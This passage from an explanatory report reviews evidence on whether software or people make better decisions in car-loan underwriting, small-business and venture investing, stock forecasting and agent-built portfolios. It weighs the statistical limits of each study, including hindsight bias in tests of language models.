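Suppose that just above a threshold the automated share is 6 percentage points higher and the default rate is 0.6 points higher. Only 6 loans in 100 changed from human to automated underwriting, so those 6 must account for the whole increase. The estimated effect on their default rate is 0.6 ÷ 6 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points.

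Khoei applied this method to 179,968 loans from 2018 to 2022, adjusted for other differences between borrowers, and measured how the effect changed once the pandemic began. The table gives the results in percentage points. Its last column comes from a broader comparison between lenders that automate all their underwriting and lenders that also use people.

| Default within | Automated minus human, before the pandemic | Change in that gap after it began | Change at fully automated lenders relative to mixed lenders |
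|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.3 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| 24 months | 0.5 | 9.1 | 1.9 |
| 36 months | 1.6 | 14.3 | 2.6 |

None of the pre-pandemic differences is statistically significant. This partly fits the car lender's experiment, since the thresholds are at fairly high credit scores, where the software had less of an advantage. But Khoei's test was also too imprecise to detect a gap like the experiment's 1.6 points. The 95% confidence interval for the 36-month figure runs from about −11 to +15 points.

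The later reversal in favour of people is statistically significant at 24 and 36 months, and more weakly at 12. The estimated difference of 14.3 percentage points is hard to accept as a general result. Only 2.7% of loans in the sample defaulted within 36 months, and loans made after the pandemic began defaulted less often than earlier ones. About a third of the loans were automated, so if automated loans in general had a default rate 14.3 points higher than the others, the overall rate would have been almost 5% even if no human-underwritten loan had defaulted. The estimate can only describe borderline loans whose underwriting changed at the threshold, and it may be too high even for those. Its confidence interval runs from about 2.5 to 26 points.

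The results also changed between versions of the paper. The July 2025 draft of *When Models Fail* used 13,924 loans and followed lending for only three quarters after the pandemic began. In that draft, automated loans did better than human-underwritten ones before the pandemic and defaulted 1.8 percentage points more often afterwards. Automated loans got worse relative to human-underwritten ones in both versions, but the starting point and the size of the change differ.

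The broader comparison covers about 4.5 million loans and gives more plausible numbers, but the lenders had very different customers. Before the pandemic, 2.2% of loans at fully automated lenders defaulted within 36 months, compared with 8.3% at mixed lenders. Relief payments may have prevented more defaults at the mixed lenders because there were more to prevent, which would make the fully automated lenders look worse by comparison. Khoei compared borrowers with similar scores and incomes, which reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it.

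### What the human underwriters changed

After the pandemic began, automated loans became larger relative to human-underwritten ones, both in dollars and as a share of the car's value. Khoei attributes this to people becoming more cautious, approving smaller loans and shorter repayment periods, while the models continued as before. The change in repayment periods is not statistically significant, and the evidence for smaller dollar amounts is fairly weak. The July draft found no significant change in loan terms, so either the tightening came later or the draft's smaller sample was not enough to detect it.

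Khoei suggests that underwriters gave less weight to credit scores that relief programmes had inflated, and expected layoffs in industries such as those closed by lockdowns. This is plausible, but the loan records contain the terms of the loans, not the reasons for them.

Lenders also raised interest rates on automated loans by about 3.3 points relative to the others, perhaps to compensate for the risk that the models were wrong. *Essays in Consumer Credit Markets* (2026), a dissertation by the same author, estimates that a one-point increase in the rate raises car-loan defaults by 0.41 points. On that estimate, the higher rates would explain about 1.4 of the 14.3 points.

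If people were making better loans, lenders had good reason to send them more applications, but the share of loans that software underwrote fell by only 2.6 percentage points. Khoei attributes this to a shortage of underwriters. Existing staff had little spare time. The pandemic was disrupting recruitment, and new staff needed training in judging applications and in the lender's policies. Before the pandemic, people underwrote about a quarter of the loans at mixed lenders, so giving them another quarter would have doubled their workload. Fully automated lenders had no underwriters. A lender that wants people to take over in a crisis therefore has to hire and train them beforehand, and pay them even in years when software may do the job better.

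### The online lenders that stopped lending

Online lenders to small businesses relied even more heavily on models. In *Models behaving badly*, Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz (2025) studied a platform that connected small firms with dozens of these lenders. In March 2020, applications more than doubled at their peak and applicants' credit quality improved. Yet by late March the number of loan offers had fallen to less than a tenth of its peak.

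The lenders mostly kept offering loans on similar terms, even to applicants who were more exposed to the pandemic, and then many stopped lending altogether rather than gradually becoming more selective. The paper's explanation is that they used their existing models until they realised the models no longer worked. Banks, which often know their borrowers and use soft information as well as data, went on lending.

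*Why Did Small Business FinTech Lending Dry Up During the COVID-19 Crisis?* (2021, revised 2022), an earlier version of the same research, gave more weight to a different cause, arguing that the lenders had mainly run short of money. Banks have deposits, but online lenders depended on credit lines and on selling their loans to investors, and both became harder to arrange when existing loans lost value. Lenders with the riskiest borrowers generally stopped lending first, while more cautious lenders continued to make offers to applicants the others had turned down. This pattern is consistent with a problem in each lender's finances, since doubts about an applicant should have affected all the lenders.

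Both explanations can be true, but an experienced loan officer could have helped only a lender whose model had stopped working, not one that had no money to lend. The study measures whether businesses got offers, not whether they would have repaid the loans, so it can't show that people would have chosen better borrowers.

### Would faster retraining have helped?

In stable conditions, the better evidence favours software, especially for risky borrowers. After a sudden change, the evidence favours loan officers, but it is weaker because nobody assigned applications at random in 2020. A lender can't simply send some types of borrower to software and others to loan officers. In Khoei's comparison of lenders, the extra defaults after the pandemic began were concentrated among borrowers with low credit scores and incomes, and the software had its largest advantage with similar borrowers in the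 earlier experiment.

A model that adapted sooner might avoid the trade-off. Khoei finds that the gap between automated and human-underwritten loans narrowed over three years, probably because lenders updated their models with new data. Faster computers would have sped up those updates only a little, since a loan made in April 2020 couldn't have a 12-month result before April 2021. Lenders could retrain on earlier signs of trouble, such as a first missed payment, but those signs were misleading in 2020 because relief programmes were keeping many borrowers up to date on their payments. A model retrained that autumn might have rated these borrowers as safer just before the support ended.

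Software that can use more than repayment records might do better. A language-model agent can read about layoffs and the end of a relief programme on the day they are announced, as an underwriter can. None of these studies tested such an agent. The car lender's system was a regression equation, and the models in the pandemic studies were trained on data about past borrowers.

A simpler option for lenders is to change the rules around the model without retraining it. A manager who expects layoffs can lower the maximum loan relative to the car's value, and the new limit applies to every automated decision the same day. This requires a few people with the authority to act rather than hundreds of extra underwriters. The manager would still have to guess how far to lower the limit, because the loans that could show the right level would not yet have had time to default.

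## Can a score pick startups better than venture investors?

Selective labels make it hard to compare venture investors with software. Lyonnet and Stern (2025), in *Machine Learning About Venture Capital Choices*, avoided much of this problem by using French government records, which cover new companies whether or not an investor backed them. The companies their model picked went on to earn more revenue than the ones venture investors had chosen. It is harder to say whether those companies would also have made investors more money.

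### Winners that French investors passed over

Every four years, the French statistical office surveys people who have just started a business. Lyonnet and Stern combined later tax records with the answers for 121,936 companies founded in 1998, 2002, 2006 and 2010. The survey supplied more than 100 facts about each founder and company, such as education, industry and plans to hire. The researchers left out anything an investor couldn't easily learn at a first look.

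Researchers trained a model on the 84,583 companies from the first three surveys to predict revenue five years after founding. They then used it to rank the 37,353 companies from 2010, of which investors had backed 120. The five-year revenue of a company founded in 2006 was not yet known in 2010, but the model's accuracy held up when the researchers dropped any one of the earlier groups.

Investors' choices often matched the model's predictions. The typical company they backed had a higher predicted chance of an exit, meaning a sale or a stock-market flotation, than 83% of all the companies. But investors also backed some companies with low predicted chances, which then did poorly. The model's top 120 companies had higher average revenue after five years than the investors' 120, and fewer of them failed.

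The records contain no investment returns, since most of these companies never had an investor. Lyonnet and Stern therefore imputed them, which means they filled in the missing figures with typical values:

return multiple = investor's final share × revenue × company value per euro of revenue ÷ amount invested

Suppose an investor pays €500,000 for 20% of a company, and later funding rounds shrink that share to 5%. If the company has revenue of €10 million and sells for three times its revenue, the investor receives €1.5 million, or three times the original investment. In the researchers' calculation, only the revenue was specific to each company. The value per euro of revenue was an industry median from American exits, and the deal terms came from other French venture deals.

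| Change to the investors' portfolio | Estimated rise in the average multiple |
|---|---|
| Drop the tenth of companies with the worst predictions | 9% |
| Drop the half with the worst predictions | 40% |
| Pick the best predictions in the same industries and places | 50% |
| Pick only from the top 1% of predictions | Nearly 200% |

If the stakes were equal, the 40% figure means that the worse half earned 0.6 times the portfolio's average multiple and the better half earned 1.4 times that average. The largest gain comes from companies that investors passed over.

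Price alone probably doesn't explain that gain. The gain would disappear only if the terms on the model's companies were as bad as the worst 8% of French early-stage deals, or the terms on the investors' own companies were as good as the best 7%. A more serious objection is that some of the companies never wanted venture money. A wholesaler can build up large revenue with a bank loan and have no reason to sell a fifth of the business. The records don't show who looked for venture investors, so Lyonnet and Stern repeated the comparison using only companies that resembled the backed ones in industry, growth plans or financial difficulties, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. Founders in one of these groups named outside funding as their main obstacle, although more than half had bank loans.

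Another problem is that the model predicted the logarithm of revenue, which shrinks the differences between large numbers. A company with a 10% chance of earning €50 million, and otherwise nothing, has five times the expected revenue of a company certain to earn €1 million. Venture investors often want the riskier company, but a model that predicts logarithms will rank it lower.

Lyonnet and Stern also trained a version to predict exits, and its picks had only as many exits as the investors' own. This comparison may understate the model's skill, because investors help their companies reach an exit. But venture investors make their money from exits, so the 200% figure is better evidence that they overlooked strong businesses than of what a fund would earn by following the model.

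### Elite schools, Paris and male founders

The investors' companies and the model's top 120 also had different kinds of founder.

| Founders who were | All companies in the 2010 test | Investors' 120 | Model's top 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates of elite schools | 6% | 27% | 11% |
| Based in Paris | 8% | 21% | 7% |
| Women | 28% | 9% | 14% |

Men, elite graduates and Parisians did succeed more often, so these shares alone don't prove that investors made mistakes. But Lyonnet and Stern found that such founders were still more likely to get money after allowing for their predicted chance of an exit. Elite graduates were about three times as likely to get backing as their prospects justified, Parisians about twice as likely, and men 1.4 times as likely.

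The researchers' explanation is that investors compare founders with the successful ones they remember. Many of those went to elite schools, so investors overestimate the advantage of an elite education, which is real but smaller than they think. The data also fit another explanation. If elite graduates in Paris apply for venture money more often than equally promising founders elsewhere, they will receive it more often even from investors who judge every applicant fairly.

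A score can reproduce these preferences if a fund trains it on its own past choices. Lyonnet and Stern built a separate model to predict whom investors would back. Using only founders' gender, age and education, it could tell a backed company from an unbacked one 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Accelerator graduates and business angels

Diag Davenport studied American companies that had already taken venture money, so he didn't have to work out which companies wanted it. According to Chicago Booth Review's *How Startup Investors Could Back More Winners* (2022), he collected data on the venture deals of 16,054 companies that had been through leading accelerators and incubators, programmes that help new companies get started. His algorithm classed up to half of the investments as "predictably bad". Investors had put in $9 billion, and he calculated that they would have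 earned $900 million more if they had put the money from the bad deals into shares or bonds.

Davenport's 10% gain is small compared with the French estimates, but he only replaced bad investments with ordinary ones in shares and bonds, and did not look for better startups. His method needs fewer assumptions because the returns on shares and bonds are known, but it can't measure what investors lost by passing over successful startups. Like the French investors, the Americans gave too much weight to founders' backgrounds, especially when the startup itself was weak.

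*It's a Peoples Game, Isn't It?!* (Blohm, Antretter and colleagues, 2020) also compared an algorithm with human investors, in this case 255 business angels on one investment platform. Business angels are individuals who invest their own money in young companies. The platform gave every angel the same key facts, short description and presentation for each company, and the researchers trained the algorithm on that information too. On average, the algorithm's choices earned higher returns than the angels' did.

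Blohm and colleagues trace the angels' lower returns to three biases. Angels preferred companies near home, overestimated their own judgment and feared losses more than they valued equal gains. Only angels who had made many investments and kept these biases under control beat the algorithm. An angel's past deals are easy to count, but judging whether she is biased takes a long record of her decisions, so the finding is hard to use when choosing whom to trust.

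### Can language models recognise a successful founder?

The models in these studies learned from tables of facts. Language models can also read a founder's biography, and *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) is a public test of how well they judge one. It contains 9,000 anonymised profiles, mostly of Americans who founded companies between 2010 and 2018. Each profile describes the founder's education, jobs and earlier company sales, and the model predicts success or failure from it.

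A company counts as a success if it was sold or went public for more than $500 million, or raised more than that from investors. The failures raised between $100,000 and $4 million but had no exit or substantial further funding within eight years. The 810 successes make up 9% of the sample. The real rate among such companies is about 1.9%, and the researchers raised it to get more stable results.

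They score models by combining precision with recall, the share of all successes that the model finds:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall ÷ (0.25 × precision + recall)

This formula gives precision more weight, on the reasoning that backing a failure costs a fund more than missing a success. Chen and colleagues tested nine models.

| Model, from most to least precise | F0.5 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
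| DeepSeek-V3 | 11.8% | 59.1% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5 | 16.2% | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| o3 | 20.9% | 42.4% | 7.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.1% | 37.6% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.2% | 29.5% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o | 25.1% | 29.1% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.1% | 17.2% | 59.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19.4% | 16.9% | 48.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 12.6% | 69.1% |

A model's F0.5 depends heavily on how often it predicts success. GPT-5's predictions of success were usually right, but it made very few of them. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest precision but identified only about 24 of the 810 successes. Predicting success for every founder would give an F0.5 of 11.0%, almost as high as DeepSeek-V3's.

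The claim that models beat investors rests on converting precision, the share of picks that succeed, into a multiple of the base rate. Leading venture firms pick successes 5.6% of the time, which is 2.9 times the real base rate. GPT-4o's precision is 3.2 times the test's base rate, so Chen and colleagues conclude that it did better, but they warn that these ratios may not hold at the real base rate.

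Among 1,000 founders in the test, 90 succeed, and GPT-4o picks about 15 of them along with 35 failures. If only 19 in 1,000 succeeded and the model made errors at the same rates, it would pick about 3 successes and 38 failures. Its precision would fall to 7.4%, but that is 3.9 times the lower base rate. The conversion therefore seems to have made the model look slightly worse, assuming the additional failures are as easy to recognise as those in the test.

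A bigger problem with the comparison is that VCBench tests only one part of an investment decision, judging a founder's career. A venture firm chooses from the founders it meets and must then persuade them to take its money, while a model can select anyone in the dataset. The firm also knows the product, the market and the price, none of which the profiles include. VCBench sets no budget and counts a $500 million company the same as a $50 billion one.

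The models may also have recognised some of the founders from training data. Chen and colleagues removed names, employers and dates, but a model with web search still identified about 15% of a sample of successful founders. When they hid only the names, GPT-4o's score rose to 36.4% and o3's to 39.6%. The researchers suspect most of the increase came from the models recognising founders.

### What newer tests have found

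All nine models are now more than a year old, and specialised systems have overtaken them. *When Career Data Runs Out* (Ihlamur, 2026) reports that the best score on VCBench's leaderboard had reached 36.6% by April 2026. That score came from a language-model system whose developers rewarded it for correct predictions during training.

Simple methods also do well. *Predicting Founder Success Without an LLM* (2026) describes a conventional model that runs on a laptop and scored 24.6% on the public half of the data, about the same as GPT-4o. Ihlamur tried a single rule that predicts success for any founder who has already sold a company or taken one public, and it scored 28.9% on 900 of the profiles.

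That rule can't identify the 84% of successful founders who had no earlier exit. After more than 120 experiments, Ihlamur found almost nothing in the career data that separated these founders from those who failed, and concluded that the data impose a ceiling of about 30%. Two leaderboard entries exceed that ceiling, so it can't be quite that firm. But even a better model can't use facts that the profiles lack, such as the quality of the idea or the strength of the team.

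A test on a British fund's investments used much richer information. In *DealsFlow*, Tang and Carson (2026) describe a system that reads each company's pitch deck and checks it against the company register and the web. A language model rates each company in six categories. Ordinary code then combines the ratings and caps high ones that lack outside support. A second call to the model looks for contradictions and can lower ratings but not raise them.

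For 142 investments at least three years old, the ranking by score correlated at 0.45 with the ranking by return multiple. For a language model without the extra checks, the correlation was 0.38. About 71% of the time, the system gave a company that survived a better score than one the fund wrote off.

But the system searched today's web, where successful companies leave more traces. It found outside support for 64% of the factual categories for companies that more than doubled the fund's money, compared with 38% for those that failed. Some of its apparent ability to predict success may therefore come from information that appeared after the fund invested. The system also scored only companies the fund had already chosen, so the test doesn't show how well it would judge the ones the fund rejected.

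The safest way to rule out hindsight is to make predictions before anyone knows the outcome. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) collected predictions about 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site. Language models and 346 managers compared the projects in pairs and predicted which of each pair would raise more. Three investors with MBAs ranked the full set.

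The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordered about 79% of the pairs correctly, compared with about 60% for the best human forecaster. Several other models also did better than every person. This is strong evidence that language models can judge a new product's appeal from its description. It is weaker evidence about venture investing, because crowdfunding takes weeks and depends on the pitch, while building a valuable company takes years. Also, few of the human forecasters were investors.

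### How much faster is automated screening?

The evidence is clearer on speed than on accuracy. In *Generative AI-powered venture screening*, Vismara, Latifi and colleagues (2026) gave a language-model agent Freigeist Capital's database of 61,814 young companies. They report that the agent screened companies 537 times faster than an analyst. One of the researchers works at Freigeist, a German venture firm.

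That figure is based on an analyst spending two hours on each company, which means the agent took about 13 seconds per company. One analyst would need more than 60 years of full-time work to cover the database, while the agent would need less than ten days. In a trial by Tang and Carson, an analyst spent 45 minutes on each application. The agent would still be 200 times faster than that.

Vismara and colleagues measured how neatly the agent sorted companies into groups of similar businesses, not whether it found better investments. An agent could sort every company perfectly without predicting which ones will succeed. On one measure, which compares each company's closeness to its own group with its closeness to the next, the agent scored 0.35 and the analyst 0.37. On another, which compares the spread between groups with the spread within them, the agent scored 70% higher than the analyst.

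The time saving also shrinks when someone checks the output. In Tang and Carson's trial of 20 applications, analysts took 44.7 minutes per application without the software and 18.9 minutes with it, including checks and corrections. This made them 2.4 times faster rather than hundreds of times faster, and 70% of the software's reports needed at least one correction.

Firms tend to use software for the initial screening and leave the later decisions to people. For *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Venture Capital*, Hellmann, Gansäuer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 people at venture firms that use AI heavily. One firm's system reduces about a thousand leads a week to a few dozen. Another firm estimates that only the top 5% to 7% of teams get a partner's direct attention. People still make the final investment decisions, but they mostly choose among companies that passed the software's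 screening.

### Why the more accurate fund can earn less

An initial screening can look accurate and still remove the companies that matter most to a venture fund. Suppose two funds each make 20 investments of equal size, and every company that doesn't succeed returns nothing.

| | Successes | Precision | Total return, in stakes | Overall multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund A | Eight at 3 times the money | 40% | 24 | 1.2 |
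| Fund B | Three at 3 times and one at 50 times | 20% | 59 | 2.95 |

Fund B picks successful startups half as often as Fund A but earns far more. Any measure that counts successes without accounting for their size, including VCBench's F0.5, can rank Fund A higher.

Fund B also depends on a single company. Without it, the fund would get back only 0.45 times its money. If the chance of holding such a company is *p*, the expected multiple is 0.45 + 2.5*p*, which exceeds Fund A's 1.2 when *p* is above 30%. Investors can't tell from one fund's record whether its chance was 20% or 40%, so even honest investors may never learn which strategy was better.

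Venture returns can be very uneven. In *YC Bench*, Benhenda (2026) cites one investor's estimate that the best 10% of companies from the accelerator Y Combinator produce 96% of investors' returns. Lyonnet and Stern similarly estimated that missing the best companies cost investors far more than backing bad ones.

Rare successes are also the hardest outcomes for a model to learn. In its table of earlier studies, *DIALECTIC* (2026) lists a model that classified 82% of companies correctly. It identified 95% of those that would have no major event within three years and 40% of those that would raise more money, but only 3% of those that would be acquired and very few of those that would go public.

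Developers can avoid waiting for rare events by training a model on an outcome they can measure sooner, but the model then learns to predict that outcome instead. Benhenda scores Y Combinator startups just before they present to investors, using sales and user figures where available and Google mentions for the rest. A simple ranking by earlier Google mentions picked 14 of the 20 top-scoring startups. But only 11 startups had published sales or user figures, so the ranking was partly using earlier Google mentions to predict later ones.

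### More survivors, fewer breakthroughs

In *Data-driven Investors*, Bonelli (2023) compared venture firms' choices as some of them began screening startups with machine learning and similar methods. These firms got better at choosing startups that would survive and raise more money, but only among businesses similar to earlier ones. They also became less likely to back breakthroughs, which he defined as companies that go public or obtain highly cited patents.

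He measured similarity by comparing the text of each startup's business description with those of earlier venture-backed startups in the same industry. After adopting the tools, firms put a larger share of their investments into businesses similar to ones that others had already tried. One would expect this from software that learns from past companies, because there are results from many predecessors of a new food-delivery service but none for the first company of its kind.

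Cautious investors might be keener on such software, in which case the tools wouldn't be causing the change. In an interview with HEC Paris, *How AI Skews VC Funding Away From Breakthroughs*, Bonelli describes testing for this using the arrival of Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power over the internet. It made software and web companies cheaper to start, so investors in those industries suddenly had many more startups to assess and a stronger reason to automate. Investors in other industries felt less of this pressure, whatever their attitude to risk. Because the firms under more pressure showed the same change in their choices, Bonelli concludes that the tools caused it.

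The test is valid only if cheap computing changed investors' choices solely by encouraging automation. But it may also have changed the startups. If it became easier to copy an existing web business, investors would have seen more familiar ideas and might have funded more of them even without any software. The causal claim is plausible, but less secure than one based on a random assignment like the car lender's.

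HEC Paris gives the direction of these effects but not their size, and a fund would need to know both to judge whether the tradeoff is worthwhile. In the example of 20 investments, replacing two failures with companies that return 3 times the money adds 0.3 to the overall multiple, while missing a company that returns 50 times the money subtracts 2.5. The software would therefore leave the fund worse off on average if it reduced the chance of holding such a company by more than 12 percentage points.

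Other evidence suggests that data tools can widen investors' choices. ECGI's *Breaking network barriers in the era of data driven venture capitalists* summarises research on investors who used such tools to find startups beyond their usual networks. After such an investor first backed a company in a region with little venture activity, activity there rose by roughly 10% to 30%.

Both findings can be true, because a familiar kind of business can come from an unfamiliar place. Software that searches company registers and web traffic may find a good booking service in a town no partner has visited, and still give a low score to an invention with no predecessors. Hellmann and colleagues report that some firms set looser cut-offs to let unusual founders through, and accept that more weak companies will get through too. A looser cut-off helps only if the unusual company scored just below the previous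 cut-off. It also gives the partners more companies to review.

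## Can automated systems manage listed investments without a human manager?

Software can already run a share portfolio without a human manager, and a handful of small funds work this way. It is much less clear whether software does better than people. Selective labels are hardly a problem here, unlike in studies of loans or startups, because share prices are public whether or not a fund buys. Hindsight is a greater problem, and it also affected some of the tests of language models on startups.

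### An automated stock analyst

Brokerage firms employ analysts to forecast share prices, usually a year ahead. In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2022) built an automated analyst to compete with them. It combined five machine-learning methods and used company accounts, the text of company disclosures, and data on industries and the economy. This information was current to just before each human forecast, but excluded the analysts' own forecasts. The study covered 6,190 companies and about 948,000 forecasts by 11,341 analysts.

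Between 2001 and 2018, the software came closer than the human analyst to the actual price 55.9% of the time. This is unsurprising, because the researchers kept improving the model until it beat analysts as a group. Most of the gap came from predictable human bias. When the researchers estimated and removed that bias, the analysts' share of wins rose from 44.2% to 48.2%, about 69% of the way to 50%.

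The software did better than people when there was a lot of public information to read. People did better on small and thinly traded companies, and on those in fast-changing industries. In the abstract as revised in 2024, Cao and colleagues also report that people do better on companies with many intangible assets, such as patents and brands, and on companies in financial distress.

This looks different from the car lender's experiment, where the software's lead was largest on complex loans. One likely reason is that the facts that made a car loan complex were in the application, whereas the value of a patent or the patience of a bank's creditors often isn't in any public document.

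Cao and colleagues then added the analysts' forecasts to the software's inputs. The combined model beat the software alone 55.8% of the time. The study counted an error as extreme if it was larger than 90% of analysts' errors on the same company over the previous three years. The combined model avoided 76.3% of the analysts' extreme errors and 32.2% of the software's, and added very few of its own. For an investor with a few large positions, avoiding such errors may matter more than having the more accurate forecast slightly more often.

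The software worked out how much weight to give the analysts, and no person reviewed the combined forecast, so a fund could use human judgment in this way without a human manager. It would still need analysts to keep making forecasts and their employers to pay for that work.

### Predicting what fund managers will do

Forecasting prices is only part of managing a fund. *Mimicking Finance* (Cohen, Lu and Nguyen, 2026) tested whether software could predict managers' trades, using the holdings of 1,706 actively managed American share funds from 1990 to 2023. For each holding, a neural network predicted whether the manager would buy more, sell some or do nothing in the next quarter. Changes of less than 1% in the number of shares counted as doing nothing. The researchers trained the network on five years of a fund's history and tested it on the following two.

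The network predicted managers' actions correctly 71% of the time, compared with 52% for a method that always predicted the manager's most common action. Managers who had been in the job longer or ran several funds were easier to predict, while those with more of their own money in the fund were harder. Trades in a fund's largest holdings were also harder to predict.

The least predictable trades went with the best returns, whether the researchers compared funds, holdings or stocks.

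| Comparison | Lead of the less predictable group |
|---|---|
| Least and most predictable fifths of funds, over four quarters | 0.79 percentage points |
| Holdings the network got wrong and those it got right, per year | 0.91 points |
| Stocks that funds traded least and most predictably, in fifths, per year | 4.24 points |

In the first comparison, the least predictable funds beat similar funds by 0.36%, and the most predictable lagged by 0.42%. Because the comparison is with similar funds, it doesn't show whether even the least predictable managers beat a cheap index fund.

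Cohen and colleagues argue that managers shouldn't be paid for behaviour that software can copy cheaply. But predicting the direction of a trade falls well short of copying it. In *Discussion of Mimicking Finance* (2025), the economist Jonathan Reuter points out that the researchers' network doesn't predict how much managers trade or exactly when. A fund that adds 2% to a holding and one that doubles it both count as buying, though the effect on returns could be very different. The researchers also didn't test what a portfolio of predicted trades would have earned.

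### Why unpredictable does not mean skilled

A manager who picked trades at random would be very hard to predict. Suppose that 18% of managers in the least predictable group have real skill, worth two percentage points a year, and the other 82% trade at random and match their peers. The group would then lead by 0.36 points a year, the same lead that Cohen and colleagues found, but an investor who chose a fund from it would have an 82% chance of getting a random trader.

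Reuter suggests other reasons why predictability and returns might be linked. When a fund's investors add or withdraw a lot of money, the manager has to trade regardless of her opinion of the stocks. These forced trades could affect both how predictable she looks and how much the fund earns. A manager may also drift into a different kind of stock, which makes her trades look unusual and ties the fund's returns to how that kind of stock performs.

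He recommended comparing returns after adjusting for such differences. Cohen and colleagues included this test in the version they published two months later, and the gap between the most and least predictable funds stayed at about 0.8 points. The gap also persisted when they allowed for how far each fund's holdings differ from its benchmark index. These results weaken the objection about style but don't address forced trades.

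Reuter also had trouble working out how large some of the effects were. When he multiplied the published estimates by the normal variation between funds, a typical change in investor flows seemed to lower the network's accuracy by 492, on a scale from 0 to 1. The later version contains the same estimate. The most likely explanation is that the paper doesn't state the units it uses. Without them, readers can't use the estimate to judge how much flows matter.

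A fund manager's employer could probably predict the manager's trades better than outside researchers, since it can ask why the manager traded and see which orders were responses to withdrawals. Software that predicts trades might therefore be more useful for questioning managers than for replacing them.

### A portfolio built by 44 agents

Ang, Azimbayev and Kim (2026), in *The Self-Driving Portfolio*, describe a system in which 44 software agents do almost all the work of dividing money between broad types of investment, such as American shares, government bonds and gold. People write the investment policy, a document that many institutions already use to set limits for human managers. The agents work within it as follows:

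1. One agent reads economic data and news and decides whether the economy is expanding, late in its cycle, in recession or recovering.
2. An agent for each type of investment forecasts its return by several methods, then picks one forecast or blends them. The result must lie within the range of the original forecasts.
3. Another agent estimates how the investments' prices move together.
4. Twenty-one agents each build a portfolio by a different method. Nineteen use standard methods, from equal amounts of everything to complex optimisation. One looks for a new method in published research, and one builds a portfolio as different as possible from the average of the others, provided its expected return is good enough for its risk.
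5. Each of the 21 criticises two other portfolios, and then they all vote. First choice gets five points, fifth choice gets one, and the worst portfolio loses two. The five leading agents then revise their proposals.
6. A final agent combines the portfolios and writes a memo for the human investment committee.

In the researchers' example, the policy sets two rules that the agents may not break: it allows only 18 types of investment, and it limits how far returns may stray from those of a benchmark of 60% shares and 40% bonds. The policy also sets targets for return, for volatility (8% to 12% a year) and for the largest fall from a peak (25%). The agents may miss these targets, but any miss has to be flagged in the memo.

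Ang and colleagues ran the system once, for March 2026. For fast-growing American companies, a method based on past returns forecast returns of 13.3% a year, and one based on current prices forecast 3.2%. A simple blend gave 8.2%, but the agent chose 6.2% because the shares were expensive. An investment committee would normally debate that kind of judgment, and it may take years to find out whether the agent was right.

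The vote had little effect on the final portfolio. The method ranked first in the vote received a weight of 3.1%, while the method ranked 19th received the largest weight, 11.1%. Ang and colleagues say this was intentional, since the vote is meant to expose errors and disagreement, and the final agent favored portfolios close to the average of all 21. A committee that hears about 42 reviews and a vote could easily assume that these decided the result.

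The final portfolio had 44.9% in shares and an expected volatility of 7.5%, slightly below the target range. Had it been held from 1996 to 2026, its largest fall would have been 25.6%, compared with 34.3% for the benchmark. Most of that difference comes from holding fewer shares. Ang and colleagues present the run as an illustration of the process, not as evidence of performance. Another run for the same month could produce different numbers.

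They also warn that agents built on the same language model may make the same mistakes. Under the earlier formula for averaging judgments, averaging 21 independent forecasts removes 95% of noise², but if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it removes only 48%. Using language models from several developers would help if those models made different mistakes.

A separate agent compares past forecasts with results and rewrites the other agents' instructions and code. A person must approve the larger changes, and the agent can't alter the investment policy. People still set the goals and decide whether to accept the portfolio, but they no longer do the analysis in between.

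### Why tests on past data flatter language models

Fund managers usually test a strategy by running it on past data. This is a fair test of a formula, because the formula gets only the figures available at the time. But a language model's training data may include what happened next, which is probably why the strategy by Sury's students seemed to predict Nvidia's rise and then failed on newer data.

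Suppose a model has no skill and is right on 50% of stocks by luck. If it has memorized what happened to 10% of them and guesses the rest, it will be right 55% of the time (10% plus half of 90%). That would look like a valuable strategy, but the model's accuracy would fall back to 50% in live trading. The effect on returns could be larger, because the memorized outcomes are likely to include the most dramatic ones.

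Researchers can hide company names and dates, or tell the model to use only the documents they supply. Ang and colleagues use such methods but don't claim to have solved the problem, since the information is still in the model. The 19 standard portfolio methods in their system can be tested properly on past data, but having a language model choose among their forecasts is enough to contaminate the result.

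A safer approach is to use a model whose training ended before the test period. Some researchers have built separate models with training cut-offs for each year or month, but these are much smaller than the leading ones. The best test of a current model is to record its decisions now and wait for the results, as the Kickstarter study did. The networks that predicted share prices and managers' trades learned from data that researchers gave them, so this problem hardly affects those studies.

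### Agents with and without analysts' ratings

Caner, Capponi and colleagues (2026) took the safer approach of using older language models in *Designing Agentic AI-Based Screening for Portfolio Investment*. They compared stock selection by two agents with selection that also used human analysts' ratings.

The first agent was a ChatGPT model that wrote rules once a year for which stocks to buy and sell, based on each company's size, recent returns and accounting value relative to its share price. The second, a smaller language model called FinBERT, scored each month's news. The system kept only the stocks that both had chosen or, if there were none, every stock that either had chosen. A formula then set how much of each to hold. In the human-assisted version, changes in analysts' published ratings counted as a third vote, and a stock needed two votes out of three.

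The table shows each approach's best Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by the volatility of returns. The figures in each column cover the same months and are after trading costs.

| How stocks were selected | October 2021 to April 2024 | November 2023 to April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 1.09 | 8.16 |
| Two agents plus analysts' ratings | 0.11 | 1.42 |
| Analysts' ratings alone | 0.19 | 3.54 |
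| No selection, formula applied to all stocks | 1.01 | 3.04 |
| S&P 500 index, for comparison | 0.27 | 2.09 |

The agents did far better without the ratings in both periods, but the second period is the last six months of the first, so the two results aren't independent. A ratio of 8.16 based on six monthly returns in a rising market is also a poor guide to what an investor could expect.

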